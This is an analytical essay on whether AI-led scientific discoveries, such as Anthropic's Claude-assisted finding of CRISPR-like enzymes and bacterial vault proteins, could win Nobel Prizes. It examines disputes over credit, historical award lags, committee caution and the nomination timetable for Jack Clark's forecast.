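Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which The Irish Times reprinted from The New York Times, reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a company he advised included them in a 2023 patent filing that lists him as a co-inventor. His group says it found the neighbouring RNA genes, which Anthropic presents as Claude's key contribution, more than a year before the announcement.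 The group had published none of this, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he had discussed the enzymes with Mestre for years.

Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on his material. The company replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system. By October, in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said that he could not show that anyone had taken his work, and that he now thought it more plausible that the search had involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are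 senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because the AI had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data.

There is no public evidence that Mestre's conversations reached the model, so his second explanation deserves more weight. The Anthropic team did not publish its exact prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it directed the model. Brzezinski's method would not help much, since experts who read the literature see a list of authors, not who thought of what. The company's scientists also weaken their own claim to have produced the work when they stress Claude's independence.

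Suppose that ARTs turned out to matter as much as CRISPR. Several groups could then claim to have produced the discovery:

- the six authors, who set the search going and tested the result
- the engineers who built Claude
- Mestre and his colleagues, if they can document that they were first
- whoever works out what the enzymes do

Yaghi's and Hell's remarks to Grove support different names on that list. Yaghi imagines a "room full of bees" working on an answer while "the people who created that system" get the credit. That favours the builders, though he was talking about a whole operation for connecting discoveries with society, so by "system" he may have meant the research programme rather than the software. For Hell, a discoverer has to see why a finding matters and confirm it in the laboratory, which favours the authors, or whichever rival does that work better.

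The history of CRISPR supports Hell's view. Researchers first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA, which is very close to what Claude's agent noticed in viruses. The 2020 chemistry prize went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, who showed how to edit genes with it, and the people who first saw the repeats got no share. If the Academy treated ARTs the same way, it would not reward noticing a pattern, so it would pass over the AI's contribution without deciding anything about AI. Mestre would probably miss out for the same reason.

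The same argument arose again in November over Anthropic's second biological result, which concerned vaults, hollow particles in animal and plant cells whose purpose nobody knows. The company's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins and found possible vault proteins in bacteria and in viruses that infect them. They tested 44 genes, and the proteins from seven of them assembled into vault-like particles. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found the result exciting but said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's vast resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, thought the work owed at least as much to conventional experiments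 as to AI.

According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Mestre objected again, saying that he had been using Claude to develop a program that models how such proteins assemble into vaults and that he found the overlap suspicious. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses. Even if both overlaps are coincidences, a committee trying to establish who was first would face this kind of dispute whenever the rival claimant had used the same company's AI.

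### An AI works almost alone

A fully autonomous discovery, with a paper by the AI explaining why it matters, is still hypothetical in biology because people do the experiments. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that robots are not close to managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Theoretical physics does not need robots, so the first such discovery may well come from that field.

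The builders of the AI are the obvious candidates, since there would be no discovery without them. But they would have made the same contribution to everything else the AI discovered. If building it counted as making each discovery, the same two or three people could win in physics and chemistry year after year. A committee would surely find that absurd, and would more likely reward them once, for the AI, as the Academy rewarded Hassabis and Jumper for AlphaFold. Later discoveries would then have no human candidate. The committee would also have to choose three people from the very large teams that build these models.

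Hell would give the prize to the person who recognises what the AI has found. That works if the AI produces thousands of results and a physicist sees that one of them changes the field. In this hypothetical case, though, the AI has explained the importance of the result itself. The physicist has done only what a careful referee does, and referees don't win Nobel Prizes for the papers they approve.

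The Academy could give the prize to the company as an institution, which it has never done in science, or it could decide that no person produced the work and choose other work that year. The committee could easily pass over the AI's discovery, since it can always find other worthy candidates. A cure for a common cancer, or something like it, would likely be an exception because the public would expect a prize. The committee would look hard for a human to receive it and would probably find one, perhaps the doctor who ran the trial. The citation would describe the doctor's work, and the AI would appear in the background material, if at all.

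The less people contribute to an AI discovery, the less reliable the Nobel Prize is as a record of it. If people and an AI make a discovery together, as Jack Clark predicts, a committee could give the prize to the people. Hiroaki Kitano's challenge is for an AI to make a discovery with hardly any human involvement. If one did, the committee might have nobody to honour, so the lack of a prize would be weak evidence that the challenge had not been met.

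## How long does a Nobel Prize take to follow a discovery?

A Nobel Prize can take most of a career to arrive, even when nobody disputes who made the discovery. The French chemist Henri Kagan was 95 when he was awarded a share of the 2026 chemistry prize for a breakthrough he made in 1986, according to The Straits Times' *Scientists Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai win 2026 Nobel chemistry prize* (2026). Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna waited only eight years for their CRISPR prize. In recent years, the gap between a discovery and its prize, usually called the award lag, has averaged nearly 30 years in the three sciences, and very few prizes have come within five years.

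### How researchers measure the lag

The wait is the year of the prize minus the year of the discovery. The prize year is on record, but researchers have to choose the discovery year themselves, because the committees do not systematically say which publications they are rewarding.

*The Nobel Prize delay*, by Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), is the best-known attempt to measure the wait and covers the science prizes from 1901 onwards. They looked for the year of each laureate's prizewinning work on the Nobel Foundation's website. Where the website was unclear, they searched the laureate's publications on Google Scholar and used the year of the paper most relevant to the prize. They also consulted biographies. They then plotted the number of years between each laureate's work and prize against the year of the award.

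A straight line did not fit the points well. The errors it left behind formed a pattern, and when the team fitted separate lines to successive periods, the later lines were steeper. So they used an exponential curve instead:

lag(t) = c × exp(αt)

Here t is the year of the award, c is a constant and α is the rate at which the lag grows. They found α to be 0.012 ± 0.002 in physics, 0.008 ± 0.002 in chemistry and 0.008 ± 0.001 in medicine. The lag in physics therefore grew by about 1.2% a year, which would double it every 58 years, while the lags in the other two fields would take about 87 years to double. The team chose this curve because it described the data with few parameters, not because a theory predicted it, and they reported much the same conclusions from a straight line.

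They also asked a simpler question, which is what share of prizes came quickly and what share came late. For this they used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes over time. The outcome here was whether a prize came within T years of the discovery:

P(lag < T) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(μ + νt)])

They estimated μ and ν from the data and found a negative ν in all three fields, which means that quick prizes are becoming rarer. The raw shares show how large the change was.

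| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

The wait changed most in physics. Before 1940 a physicist was more than five times as likely to win within ten years as to wait over 20, but after 1985 a physicist was four times as likely to wait over 20 years as to win within ten. Medicine had less room to slow down because nearly a quarter of its early prizes already came after more than 20 years, the largest share of the three fields.

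### Longer waits since the 1950s

In physics, medicine and chemistry, the wait has grown faster since the 1950s than in the trend Becattini's team fitted to the whole history of the prize. Jichao Li and his collaborators compiled a database of the careers and prizewinning papers of nearly all science laureates. In their data, the average wait in physics rose from 12 years in the 1950s to 28 in the 2010s. In medicine it rose from 13 years to 29, and in chemistry from 16 to 30. Where the prizewinning work took several years, the wait is counted from the midpoint. These increases equal about 1.4% a year in physics and medicine and 1.1% in chemistry.

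An analysis that Nature reported in September 2023 found similar average waits over the preceding decade. *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, Scientific American's reprint of the report, gives 30 years for chemistry, the longest of the three sciences, and 26 for medicine, the shortest. The two counts agree on chemistry and differ by three years on medicine. Slightly different decades and different ways of choosing the start of the wait could explain the difference.

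According to the same article, almost half of laureates "now" wait more than 20 years. This looks too low for the present, since Becattini's team already found 49% to 60% for prizes after 1985. The figure makes more sense if it covers the prize's entire history, because waits were shorter in the early decades.

Those early decades distort the all-time average in the same way. From 1901 to 2019, the lag averaged 17 years in medicine and roughly 18 in physics and chemistry. Using those averages to predict when a discovery made today would win could easily give a date ten years too early.

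### The prizes of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Nine science prizes went to 22 laureates in the last three years. In the table below, the lag starts in the year of each laureate's first key publication on the prizewinning work.

| Prize | Key publications | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 2024 | Ambros and Ruvkun on microRNA, 1993 | 31 |
| Physics 2024 | Hopfield's network, 1982; Hinton's Boltzmann machine, 1985 | 42; 39 |
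| Chemistry 2024 | Baker's designed protein, 2003; Hassabis and Jumper's AlphaFold, 2021 | 21; 3 |
| Medicine 2025 | Sakaguchi on regulatory T cells, 1995; Brunkow and Ramsdell on the gene behind them, 2001 | 30; 24 |
| Physics 2025 | Clarke, Devoret and Martinis on quantum tunnelling in a circuit, 1985 | 40 |
| Chemistry 2025 | Metal-organic frameworks: Robson, 1989; Kitagawa, 1997; Yaghi, 1999 | 36; 28; 26 |
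| Medicine 2026 | Hegemann and Nagel's light-sensitive protein, 2002; Deisseroth's use of one in nerve cells, 2005 | 24; 21 |
| Physics 2026 | Halzen and IceCube's neutrinos from beyond the solar system, 2013 | 13 |
| Chemistry 2026 | Kagan on mirror-image molecules, 1986; Soai's self-copying reaction, 1995 | 40; 31 |

Reports of the announcements support most of the later dates. Business Standard's *Nobel Prize 2026 in chemistry awarded to Henri B Kagan and Kenso* (2026) dates Kagan's work to 1986 and Kenso Soai's key step to 1995. It also reports that Soai achieved a reaction with only one of the two mirror images in 2003. Népszava's *Fénnyel kapcsolják az idegsejteket* (2026) says that Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel described two light-sensitive proteins from algae in 2002 and 2003. Business Today's *Nobel Prize in Medicine 2026 goes to Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann* (2026) dates Karl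 Deisseroth's publication to 2005. South China Morning Post's *2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry awarded to Kitagawa, Robson and Yaghi* (2025) traces the frameworks, which are porous crystals, to 1989.

The 22 laureates waited an average of 28 years for the prize, and the median wait was 29. Nineteen waited more than 20 years. Only Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, whose prize was for an AI system, won within ten years.

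These figures allow a rough check on the trend from 2014. If the lag had kept growing from its 2010s average at the rates Becattini's team found, it would have reached about 32 years in physics and medicine and 33 in chemistry by 2025. The actual averages for 2024 to 2026 are higher in physics, at 36 years, but lower in medicine, at 26, and in chemistry, at a little under 24. Most of the gap in chemistry is due to AlphaFold, since the remaining six laureates averaged 30 years.

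The wait may have stopped growing, at least for now. The overall average of 28 years is about the same as in the 2010s, even though the table counts from the first key paper rather than the midpoint, which tends to make the recent lags longer. But three years of prizes are too few to reject a trend established over a century.

The study also found that the age at which laureates win was rising by about 0.4% a year in physics, 0.34% in chemistry and 0.2% in medicine. It extended these curves to 2100 and projected, in a forecast that cannot be checked yet, that the average new laureate in physics or chemistry would be older than the average life expectancy in the United States. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2014), the same team's version for the magazine Physics Today, concluded that future candidates in those two fields would most likely die before they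 could win.

That conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports. Life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, so a chemist who has reached 70 can expect to live well past that average. The average age of laureates also can't keep climbing along a smooth curve, because the oldest candidates die and only the living can win. Santo Fortunato, one of the six, seems to accept this. He told Nature that the growth in the gap "has to stop at some point" and suggested rethinking the ban on posthumous prizes.

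The laureates' ages in 2026 varied widely. Kagan was 95 and Soai was 76, while the medicine laureates were 54, 71 and 73, according to Outlook India's *Three Scientists Wins Medicine Nobel For Light-Controlled Nerve-Cell Research* (2026). Deisseroth published his result at 33 and waited two decades for the prize.

### When does the wait begin?

Every lag in the table depends on which date is chosen for the discovery, and for some prizes that choice largely determines the lag. The 2013 physics prize is the extreme case. In 1964, Peter Higgs and François Englert published their theory of how particles get their mass, and in 2012 physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, found the particle that confirmed it. The lag is 49 years from the theory and one year from the confirmation. Becattini's team counts from the theory because that is the work the laureates did.

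The wait for Francis Halzen's 2026 Nobel Prize for IceCube has at least three possible starting points. It was 38 years from his 1988 proposal and 15 years from the detector's completion in 2011. Outlook India's *Francis Halzen Wins Nobel Physics Prize* (2026) dates the announcement of the first high-energy neutrinos from outside the solar system to 2013, 13 years before the prize.

The table uses 2013 because nobody knew before then whether the idea would lead to a discovery. But the prize citation mentions both the observatory and the discovery, so there is also a case for 1988. Using 1988 would raise the average physics lag for 2024 to 2026 from 36 years to 40. Changing the date for one laureate would therefore shift the average by as much as the fitted curve predicts for a decade.

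AlphaFold's lag is short, but it ranges from about two years to almost four depending on which event counts as the discovery. DeepMind's second version of the system won a blind test of protein-structure prediction around the start of December 2020, almost four years before the prize. The main paper followed in July 2021, three years before. In July 2022, two years before, the company released predicted structures for nearly every known protein. The choice of date hardly affects an average, but it could decide a bet on a prize within three years.

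Work done in stages has the same problem on a smaller scale. Soai's lag is 31 years if counted from his 1995 reaction, but 23 if counted from 2003, when he got the result he was after. The lag for the 2025 physics prize is easier to measure because the laureates did their experiments close together in time. Aktuálně.cz's *Nobelovu cenu za fyziku získala trojice vědců* reports that they did them in the 1980s, using electrical circuits large enough to hold in the hand.

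The year of the key paper is the best date to use for a discovery when comparing fields and decades, because nearly every discovery has one and outsiders can look it up. For a forecast about AI, the date has to match what the forecaster predicted. If an AI proposes a theory in 2027, physicists confirm it in 2040 and the Academy rewards it in 2042, the lag is 15 years when counted from the proposal, as for the Higgs prize. But somebody who thinks a discovery needs confirmation would date it to 2040, and would say that a prediction of a discovery in 2027 had failed even though the prize eventually came.

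### How many prizes come quickly?

The wait for a Nobel Prize averages nearly 30 years, but some prizes come sooner, so a forecaster also needs to know how often that happens. Becattini's team reports the shares of prizes awarded within 10 and 20 years of the discovery. Prizes awarded in less than 10 years are few enough to list.

There were 126 science prizes from 1985 to 2026. A generous way to count is to include a prize if at least one of its laureates published the key work no more than three years earlier. On that rule there are five:

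- physics 1987, for superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures (published 1986)
- chemistry 1988, for the structure of a protein complex used in photosynthesis (1985)
- chemistry 1997, for John Walker's structure of the enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's energy carrier (1994)
- physics 2017, for LIGO's detection of gravitational waves (2016)
- chemistry 2024, for AlphaFold (2021)

Extending the limit to five years adds four more prizes: the 1985 physics prize for the quantum Hall effect (1980), the 1986 physics prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope (1982), the 2003 chemistry prize for Roderick MacKinnon's structure of a potassium channel (1998), and the 2006 chemistry prize for Roger Kornberg's pictures of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA (2001). That makes nine of 126, or about 7%. Counting a borderline case such as the 2005 physics prize, part of which rewarded a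 laser technique from around 1999 or 2000, could raise this to 8%.

| Wait of no more than | Prizes since 1985 | The 22 laureates of 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | About 4% | 9% |
| 5 years | About 7% | 9% |
| 10 years | About 14% (medicine 9%, physics 15%, chemistry 18%) | 9% |
| 20 years | About 46% (physics 40%, chemistry 48%, medicine 51%) | 14% |

In the middle column, the first two rows come from the list above and run to 2026. The other two are simple averages of the three fields in Becattini's study, which ends around 2013, and the 20-year figures come from subtracting the prizes that took longer from the total. The shares for 3 and 5 years are somewhat high because a whole prize is counted even if only one laureate's work was recent. For example, the 1997 chemistry prize is counted because of Walker, who received a quarter of it, although the other two laureates had done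 their work decades before him.

Of the nine quick prizes, five were in chemistry, four were in physics, and none were in medicine. Four of the chemistry prizes were for the three-dimensional structure of a protein or a group of proteins, which other scientists can check against the data soon after it appears. The fifth was for AlphaFold. Three of the physics prizes were for something that experimenters had measured or detected, and the fourth was for a new microscope.

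The right-hand column covers only 22 people, and the 9% in its top row depends on dating AlphaFold from the 2021 paper. Dating it from the 2020 test would reduce that figure to zero. The bottom row is stronger evidence. Only three of the 22 (14%) won within 20 years, compared with 46% of laureates in the decades after 1985. Two others waited 21 years, so a small change in the dates could raise the share to 23%, but that is still half the earlier figure. A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a prize within 20 years is therefore probably well below 46%.

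From 1901 to 2019, 24% of laureates in chemistry, 29% in medicine and 31% in physics won within ten years of their discovery. These shares are a poor guide to the wait today, because most of the quick prizes date from a period when science was much smaller and physics laureates could expect to win before the age of 40.

### The discoveries missing from the data

All of these figures cover only discoveries that have already won. They leave out work that has yet to win or never will, so they understate the wait for a new discovery.

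Suppose, for example, that scientists make ten Nobel-level discoveries in one year. One wins a prize within ten years, four win later and five never win. A study of laureates would include only the five winners, so 20% of its prizes would have come within ten years, even though only 10% of the discoveries won that soon. Nobody knows what proportion of Nobel-level discoveries go unrewarded, but if it is half, the shares in the last table should be halved before they are applied to a new discovery.

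Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure survival. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, and leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Researchers therefore include them and record that they survived at least until the study ended. Doing the same for the Nobel Prize would require a list of every discovery that deserves it, including those that have not yet won.

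Becattini's team organised the data by award year, and they point out that later awards for work already published therefore cannot change the points on their graphs. Organising it by year of discovery would misleadingly make recent science appear to win remarkably fast. Every discovery published since 2016 that has a prize today got it within ten years, because slower ones haven't had time to win, so AlphaFold would look typical. But the team's method measures how old the winning work is in a given year, while a forecaster wants to know how long this year's work will take to win. When the lag is growing, that wait is longer than the age of the work winning now.

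The bar on posthumous prizes shortens the average wait, because the candidates who would have waited longest are the most likely to die before they can win. If Kagan had died at 94, the Academy might have given the 2026 chemistry prize to Soai alone. Kagan's discovery would have been just as important, but his 40-year wait would be missing from the data, and the average for that prize would have been 31 years instead of about 36.

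Gero Miesenböck's work on optogenetics, the use of light to control nerve cells, is missing from tables of award lags for another reason. In 2002, three years before Deisseroth's paper, he made chosen neurons respond to light by adding genes for light-sensitive proteins. The Japan Prize Foundation honoured the two men together and described Deisseroth's work as an improvement on the earlier technique. The 2026 medicine prize, 24 years after Miesenböck's work, went to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel, which filled all three places. The mapping of the human genome, whose first drafts came out in 2001, is also missing from the tables.

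The shares are therefore best treated as upper limits for a new Nobel-level discovery, unless the committees start awarding prizes sooner. A better estimate would need that list of unrewarded work, and somebody would have to decide which discoveries belong on it without using the prize as a guide.

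## Why do the committees wait, and would AI discoveries be recognised sooner?

Alfred Nobel wanted his prizes to go to work done "during the preceding year", but science laureates now wait nearly 30 years on average. Under §2 of the statutes, older work can win if its significance has only recently become clear. The 1995 awards were all for work at least 15 or 20 years old, and after them Lindahl's *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes* described a dilemma. The committees are supposed to reward recent work, but they also want work that other scientists have tested and accepted, and original ideas usually meet resistance first.

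AI could shorten the wait only where the committees are waiting for something that AI can speed up.

### Is the result right?

Lars Brink, a particle theorist, served on the Nobel Committee for Physics in eight different years. "It is such a prestigious prize that we cannot make mistakes," he told Johnston (2019) in *Inside the Nobels*. By the end of each February, he said, the committee has cut about 400 nominations to some 20 preliminary candidates. It then asks specialists for a new report on each, even if it commissioned one the year before. An eventual winner may have five or so old reports on file, so a strong candidate can spend years under review.

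Sven Lidin, who chaired the chemistry committee in 2014, defended this caution by saying that quite a few of the amazing discoveries claimed every year turn out to be less amazing than everyone thought. *Scientists sound alarm over long wait for Nobel prize* (Harmsen, 2014) quotes him and gives cold fusion as an example. In 1989 two scientists announced that they could produce nuclear fusion at close to room temperature, which would have solved most of the world's energy problems, but 25 years later nobody had confirmed their claim.

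The 1926 medicine prize, awarded to the Danish researcher Johannes Fibiger, is the standard warning against haste. The Nobel Foundation's page *Johannes Fibiger* describes the work it rewarded. In 1913 he reported that rats developed cancer after eating cockroaches that carried the larvae of a parasitic worm. Later researchers found that the growths had more to do with a lack of vitamin A in the rats' diet than with the worm, and that many of them were probably not cancer.

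But the committee didn't rush to reward Fibiger, whose claim was 14 years old when he received the prize. According to *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1926*, it decided in 1926 that none of that year's nominations was good enough, held the prize over, and gave it to him in 1927. Cold fusion, by contrast, was in serious doubt within weeks, because laboratories around the world tried to repeat it and most failed. Waiting protects a committee only if other scientists test the claim in the meantime, and testing is the part of the delay that AI is most likely to shorten.

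The mistake may have made later committees more careful. Gizmodo reports that some people blame it for the delay in rewarding similar cancer research. The most likely example is Peyton Rous, who found in 1911 that a virus can cause tumours in chickens but won only in 1966. It is hard to know how much of that wait was due to Fibiger, since many scientists doubted for decades that viruses had much to do with cancer.

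### Does it matter enough?

Lidin said that the chemistry committee wants to reward whoever opened "the first door" to a new insight, and that such work typically takes about 20 years to lead to a prize. That makes sense, because a result can be correct for years before other people have built on it enough to show how important it is.

The 1988 awards show how much the wait depends on the type of discovery. Pendlebury, in *From Discovery To Recognition*, pointed out that the physics prize was for an experiment done 26 years earlier, while the chemistry prize was for work done between 1982 and 1985. The physicists had shown that there is more than one kind of neutrino, and the full importance of this became clear as theorists fitted it into their account of the fundamental particles. The chemists had worked out the structure of a protein complex used in photosynthesis, and biochemists could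 see the value of the result right away.

Committees can also misjudge when a discovery is ripe. In 1956, Brink said, the physics committee first planned to honour William Shockley, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain for inventing the transistor in 1947. It then decided that nine years was too soon and recommended giving no prize. The Academy overruled it, and the three men won for a device now used in radios and phones.

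Einstein's theory of relativity fared much worse, and no physics prize explicitly honoured it until 2020. Mats Larsson, another member of the physics committee, writes in The Conversation that some members in the early 1920s were sceptical of the theory, although there was enormous pressure to honour Einstein. They compromised by rewarding his explanation of the photoelectric effect.

### Whose turn is it?

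Even a discovery that everyone accepts has to compete with others for the prize. *Sweden is calling* (Polemis and Stengos, 2021) reports that Becattini's team, whose figures on the wait appear above, attributed part of the growing delay to the rising number of scientists. There are far more researchers than in 1901, but still only three science prizes a year. When the physics committee has 20 candidates and can choose at most three people, most of them will have to wait, however good they are.

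Choosing the people takes time too. Brink said that the committee for the 2011 physics prize, awarded for the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, worked "for a long time" to pick one or two people from each of two large teams. For prizes in particle theory, he had to reconstruct who had done what decades before. Sometimes there may be no good way to choose. About 850 physicists on two experiments at Fermilab, near Chicago, discovered the top quark in 1995, and Physics World warned that it would be difficult to single out three of them. The Academy has never given a prize for that discovery.

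Polemis and Stengos tried to measure some of these effects with a regression on 525 science laureates from 1901 to 2008. Each extra person sharing the award for the same work was associated with about 1.2 more years of waiting, and theoretical work waited about 3.3 years longer than experimental work. These estimates are rough. In physics, sharing was associated with shorter waits, though not reliably. The model also implies that waits have been getting slightly shorter once other factors are held constant, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence.

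The result for theory is still plausible, because a theory usually has to wait for somebody to test it. It also counts against the idea that AI will win quickly, because theoretical physics, where an AI could most easily work alone, is also where a discovery is likely to wait longest for confirmation.

### What the fast prizes have in common

Three physics prizes show how quickly the Academy can act. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any other known material, and they won in 1987. Physicists at CERN announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, and Peter Higgs and François Englert won in October 2013. The LIGO team announced its first gravitational waves in February 2016, days after that year's nominations closed, and its leaders won in 2017.

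In all three cases scientists knew in advance why the discovery would matter, so nobody had to wait 20 years to see its importance. They had been looking for better superconductors for most of the century, Einstein had predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the Higgs boson was the missing piece of the standard theory of particles.

Other people could also check the results quickly. Other laboratories could bake the new ceramics, and several confirmed the effect within months. At CERN, two teams running separate detectors both found the new particle. LIGO's two detectors, about 3,000 kilometres apart, recorded the same signal within a few milliseconds of each other, and the team announced further detections before the prize.

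But the Higgs prize was quick only if you count from 2012, when the particle was detected. Lidin used the case to argue that the process is almost impossible to speed up, because the theory was nearly half a century old by the time of the prize. Robert Brout, who developed the theory with Englert, had died in 2011. If an AI proposed an equally good theory, people would still have to build a collider to test it.

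A discovery that answers a long-standing question and can be checked quickly is not guaranteed a fast prize either. The top quark was one such discovery. Kenso Soai's reaction, which earned him a share of the 2026 chemistry prize, helped to solve a mystery that was more than a century old, according to the committee's chair, quoted in Business Standard. He still waited 23 years after achieving the full effect. Francis Halzen's wait had more than one cause. According to the dates in Fattaruso (2026), *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*, he needed 25 years to get from his first sketch of IceCube to the evidence, and the Academy took another 13 to reward it. Better software might have saved some of the 25 years, but drilling deep holes in Antarctic ice would still have been slow.

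### The case for a shorter wait

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI discoveries can win sooner, and it closely fits the pattern of the fast prizes. It addressed a 50-year-old problem. The blind test it won in 2020 used structures that experimenters had measured but not yet published, so DeepMind could not mislead itself or others about how well the system worked. AlphaFold was also useful straight away. The Academy said in 2024 that more than two million people in 190 countries had used it.

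Companies that want to show off an AI have good reasons to choose famous open problems with a clear test, because the fame makes a result easy to explain and the test makes it hard to dispute. If they keep choosing such problems, AI discoveries should win the prize sooner than the average discovery, simply because of the kind of problem they solve.

AI may also speed up the checking. Michael Levitt, a 2013 chemistry laureate, told Grove that "in less than 10 years, all experiments will be done automatically", with students designing experiments for robots to carry out. Even if he is only half right, other laboratories could repeat an important result in weeks, whereas now they might need years to find the money and staff. If robot laboratories had repeated Fibiger's worm experiments on rats in 1914, they might have disproved his claim sooner.

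### The case against

Omar Yaghi is enthusiastic about using AI in his own laboratory but does not expect it to shorten the wait by much. He told Grove that it "naturally takes time" to develop an invention until it has proved useful to society. Even if a new technique immediately answered questions that people had been asking for 30 years, he said, a committee would still have to know that it was "not just a flash in the pan".

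His argument is strongest for medicines and materials. An AI may design an Alzheimer's drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need several years to see whether patients who take it keep their memories. His argument is weaker for physics. Neither the Higgs boson nor gravitational waves had any practical use at the time of their prizes. §5 requires only that "experience or expert scrutiny" has shown a work to be outstanding, so a committee can reward a discovery on the judgement of experts before anybody has found a use for it.

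Walter Gilbert, who won the chemistry prize in 1980, also warns that AI models learn from scientific papers, some of which contain errors or invented results, so their findings may need more checking than a careful scientist's. He thinks that big discoveries happen when an experiment turns up something nobody expected. If he is right, the AI discoveries that win quickly will mostly be answers to old questions, while those that open new fields will wait about as long as such discoveries always have. That seems the most likely outcome. The optimists' one very good example answered an old question, so it doesn't show that AI discoveries that open new fields would be recognised quickly.

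### How many discoveries can the prizes reward?

Checking discoveries faster does not help much if more good discoveries pass the check than the prizes can reward. Each prize can reward at most two works, so the three science prizes can reward at most six works a year, or 60 in a decade.

The committees rarely split a prize between two works. The nine science prizes of 2024 to 2026 rewarded ten works out of a possible 18. The limit of three people per prize is probably one reason. If a committee splits a prize between two works, at least one of them must have a single laureate, and few discoveries now have one obvious discoverer.

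If Dario Amodei's forecast for biology came true, it would put this system under great strain. In his October 2024 essay, he predicted that powerful AI could bring about in five to ten years the progress that biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100. He reasoned that AI could increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold.

If he is right, biology will make at least 50 years of progress in ten. From 1977 to 2026 the medicine prize rewarded 55 works, counting a prize split between two separately cited discoveries as two. (The Nobel Assembly split it this way in 1977, 1981, 2008, 2011 and 2015. It also split the 2014 money, but under one citation.) If the next 50 years would have been about as productive without the speed-up, those ten years would yield about 55 discoveries of that standard, and the medicine prize could reward only 20 of them, at two a year. The table also shows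 a century of progress in the same ten years.

| Works the medicine prize rewards in ten years | Left over from 55 (50 years of progress) | Left over from 110 (100 years of progress) |
|---|---|---|
| 11, at the pace since 1977 | 44 | 99 |
| 20, the maximum under §4 | 35 | 90 |
| 30, if an amendment allowed three works per prize | 25 | 80 |

The last row is about the most the rules could allow under the 1898 settlement with Nobel's heirs. Even if biologists discovered nothing else in the meantime, the Assembly would need another 17 or 18 years at the present maximum to award prizes for the remaining 35 discoveries, and many of the discoverers would die before then.

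The calculation is crude, and two things would ease the problem. First, the chemistry prize often goes to biological work. If biology took every place in both prizes, the committees could reward 40 biological works in the decade, but that would still be too few and would leave nothing for the rest of chemistry. Second, the Assembly can combine related discoveries in one award. The citation in the Nobel Assembly's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026) covers both light-gated ion channels and optogenetics, the technique that grew out of them. With some ingenuity, a committee could fit a good deal of an AI's output under one heading.

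The problem would be even worse because the 55 works are only the ones that won, so there must have been more deserving discoveries, and new ones would join an existing queue. The Assembly could cope with a smaller acceleration. The medicine prize could have rewarded 100 works since 1977, so discoveries could come up to about 1.8 times as fast, provided that the Assembly could narrow the names to three each year.

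The committees might also raise their standards. Yaghi told Grove that chemists used to work in "a world of scarcity", in which a new material with a magnificent property could start a field and win a Nobel Prize. He thinks AI will produce such materials in large numbers, so the winners will be people who make a major difference to society. A discovery that would have won in 1990 might then not reach the shortlist in 2040, and a forecaster who had called it Nobel-level would have been right only by the old standard.

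A committee can also reward discoveries in any order. AlphaFold won ahead of decades of older work in chemistry, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease would probably win ahead of older work too. A glut of discoveries would therefore barely reduce the chances of the most spectacular one. It would mostly delay the solid, important work that already takes 30 years to win, and some of that work would never win.

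## What do the rules and the wait do to a forecast with a date?

Jack Clark wrote that the discovery he forecast would come in April 2027. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which relays The Guardian's account of his lecture, puts it "within 12 months" of 20 May 2026. On either version, no Nobel committee could honour a discovery made at the end of the forecast period before that period is over.

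Nominations for a Nobel Prize close on 1 February, so a discovery published and nominated by the end of January 2027 could win that October. A discovery made in April or May would miss that round. Under the Nobel Foundation's rules for physics and chemistry, the committees send out the next invitations to nominate in September 2027, and the Academy votes on those nominations in the autumn of 2028. A prize therefore could not confirm a discovery made in April 2027 until October 2028, 18 months later.

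The shortest possible wait depends on the month of publication. A paper published in late January and nominated the same week could win about eight months later. A paper published in the first week of February could win only after about 20 months. The fast physics prizes for superconductors, the Higgs boson and LIGO all came in the first October that this timetable allowed. For nearly everyone else the timetable hardly matters, because 20 months is short compared with a wait of 28 years.

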